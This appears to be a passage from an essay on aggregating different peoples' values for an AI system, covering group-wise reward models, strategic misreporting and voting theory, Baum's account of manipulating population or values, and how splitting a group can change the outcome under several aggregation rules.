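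The method starts with an estimate of the number of groups and a reward model for each. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time improving it for the group it currently serves worst.

In a small experiment, 80 per cent of the preferences favoured cheerful film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced cheerful reviews that were too long, while the new method produced cheerful, short ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both cheerful and short.

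Chakraborty and colleagues then used a larger model and two groups of people simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted each group's choices with about 70 per cent accuracy. When one group was ten times as large, accuracy was 72 per cent for the majority but only 42 per cent, worse than guessing, for the minority. The next table shows how often the trained models' answers beat the original model's for each group, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

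| Pair of groups | Ordinary training, 10:1 majority | Ordinary training, minority | Worst-off rule, same majority group | Worst-off rule, same minority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| P2 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| P3 | 56.0% | 45.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |

The minorities gained about ten points or more, and the majorities lost nothing. The test used only 50 prompts, so the small differences for the majorities mean little. The method also found the correct groups within four rounds, but the researchers had created exactly two groups with clearly different tastes. Real peoples overlap, so the method would put a Catalan who votes like a Castilian in the wrong group.

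### Misreporting values

Every one of these methods gives someone a reason to cheat. In the river example, a different people can profit from a false report under each rule:

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result | True gain to the people that lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | X | The middle people values Y at 11 instead of 5 | Y | From 1 to 5 |
| Nash product | Y | The smallest people values Y at 2 instead of 3 | Z | From 3 to 4 |
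| Worst-off | Z | The largest people values Z at 2 instead of 4 | Y | From 4 to 5 |

Rankings leave less room for exaggeration but do not remove the incentive to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, every voting rule that always produces a single winner either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. Peoples could also overstate their disagreement points. Critch mentions this danger and adds that parties might misreport their beliefs to make the machine's decisions look more important to them.

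An AI that inferred values from a people's whole way of life would be harder to deceive than one that relied on reports. But a government could still stage the evidence or change what its citizens want.

### Changing the population or its values

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, classifies manipulation by whether it alters who counts, how the AI measures their values, or how it combines them. Designers can manipulate all three when they build the system, for instance by counting only their allies or asking loaded questions. Others can manipulate the first two later by changing the population.

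In Baum's most extreme example, one country invests in AI and another in weapons. The first designs its AI to follow the values of everyone alive. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the killers' values. Past killing has a similar effect. Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger part of humanity if colonisers had not killed so many of them, so an AI that counts only the living gives their values less weight because of those crimes.

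Separate bases change these incentives. In a pool, killing or expelling half of a people halves its weight. If the AI counts peoples equally, the survivors keep their people's full voice, and an attacker gains no influence unless it destroys the people completely or changes their values. Weighting peoples by population would bring back the incentive to reduce a rival's numbers and the incentive for governments to raise their own birth rates.

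But separate bases give a government more to gain from indoctrinating its own people. Re-educating 5 million people hardly affects a pool of 8 billion. Under the unweighted Nash product or the worst-off rule, those 5 million may count as a whole people. Their government could teach them to find every compromise unbearable, and under the worst-off rule their sincere misery would then decide the outcome. Indoctrination is harder to correct for than lying, because the AI would be measuring their values accurately.

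Extrapolation offers some protection, since people who knew how their government had shaped them might reject what it taught. But the AI cannot treat all influence as manipulation. Baum considers ethics teaching and honest persuasion good ways to change society's values, and someone has to distinguish these from propaganda and forced assimilation. Baum argues that the designers cannot derive this distinction from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers have already allowed.

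### Splitting a people to gain a second voice

A people can also gain by dividing itself under the unweighted Nash product, as it could under the voting rules. Suppose the river's largest people split into four peoples with identical values. X would score 10⁴ × 1 × 1, or 10,000, against 9,375 for Y and 4,096 for Z. The largest people would get the plan it wanted without changing anyone's opinion. If the AI raised each people's gain to the power of that people's share of the population, the four new peoples would have the same combined influence as the old one, and splitting would achieve nothing. Splitting would also achieve nothing under the weighted sum, for the same reason.

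Polis's measure has no such protection, because it multiplies group rates without regard to size. If 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another support a comment, it scores 0.54 and beats a comment with 70 and 75 per cent, which scores 0.525. If the second group is split into two groups with the same opinions, the scores become 0.32 and 0.39, and the second comment wins. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that results can vary a great deal with the choice of groups and, on its page *Opinion Group*, that there is no one "right way" to detect them. Averaging over many divisions, as Blair and colleagues propose, prevents this way of changing the result but creates another, since someone could flood the discussion with comments that divide people along a favoured line. Blair and colleagues rely on moderators to prevent this.

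Splitting a people into identical copies does not affect the worst-off rule, because the lowest value stays the same, but splitting it along a real disagreement can. Suppose the middle people's value of 4 for Z is the average of one half's 7 and the other half's 1, while both halves value Y at 5. If the unhappy half becomes a people of its own, the lowest value for Z drops from 4 to 1, and the AI chooses Y instead. Its neighbours might call this manipulation. The unhappy half could reply that the rule is meant to protect the worst-off, and that the average had hidden how low its value was.

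The AI cannot decide between them by examining the formula, because the formula needs a list of peoples first. The union could at least reduce the gain from opportunistic splits by weighting peoples by population and requiring a long delay before a new people's separate voice took effect. Yudkowsky's base leaves out the dead, which would let the attackers in Baum's example benefit from their crime. To prevent this, the union could also record the bases on a fixed date and have the AI keep counting anyone killed after it.
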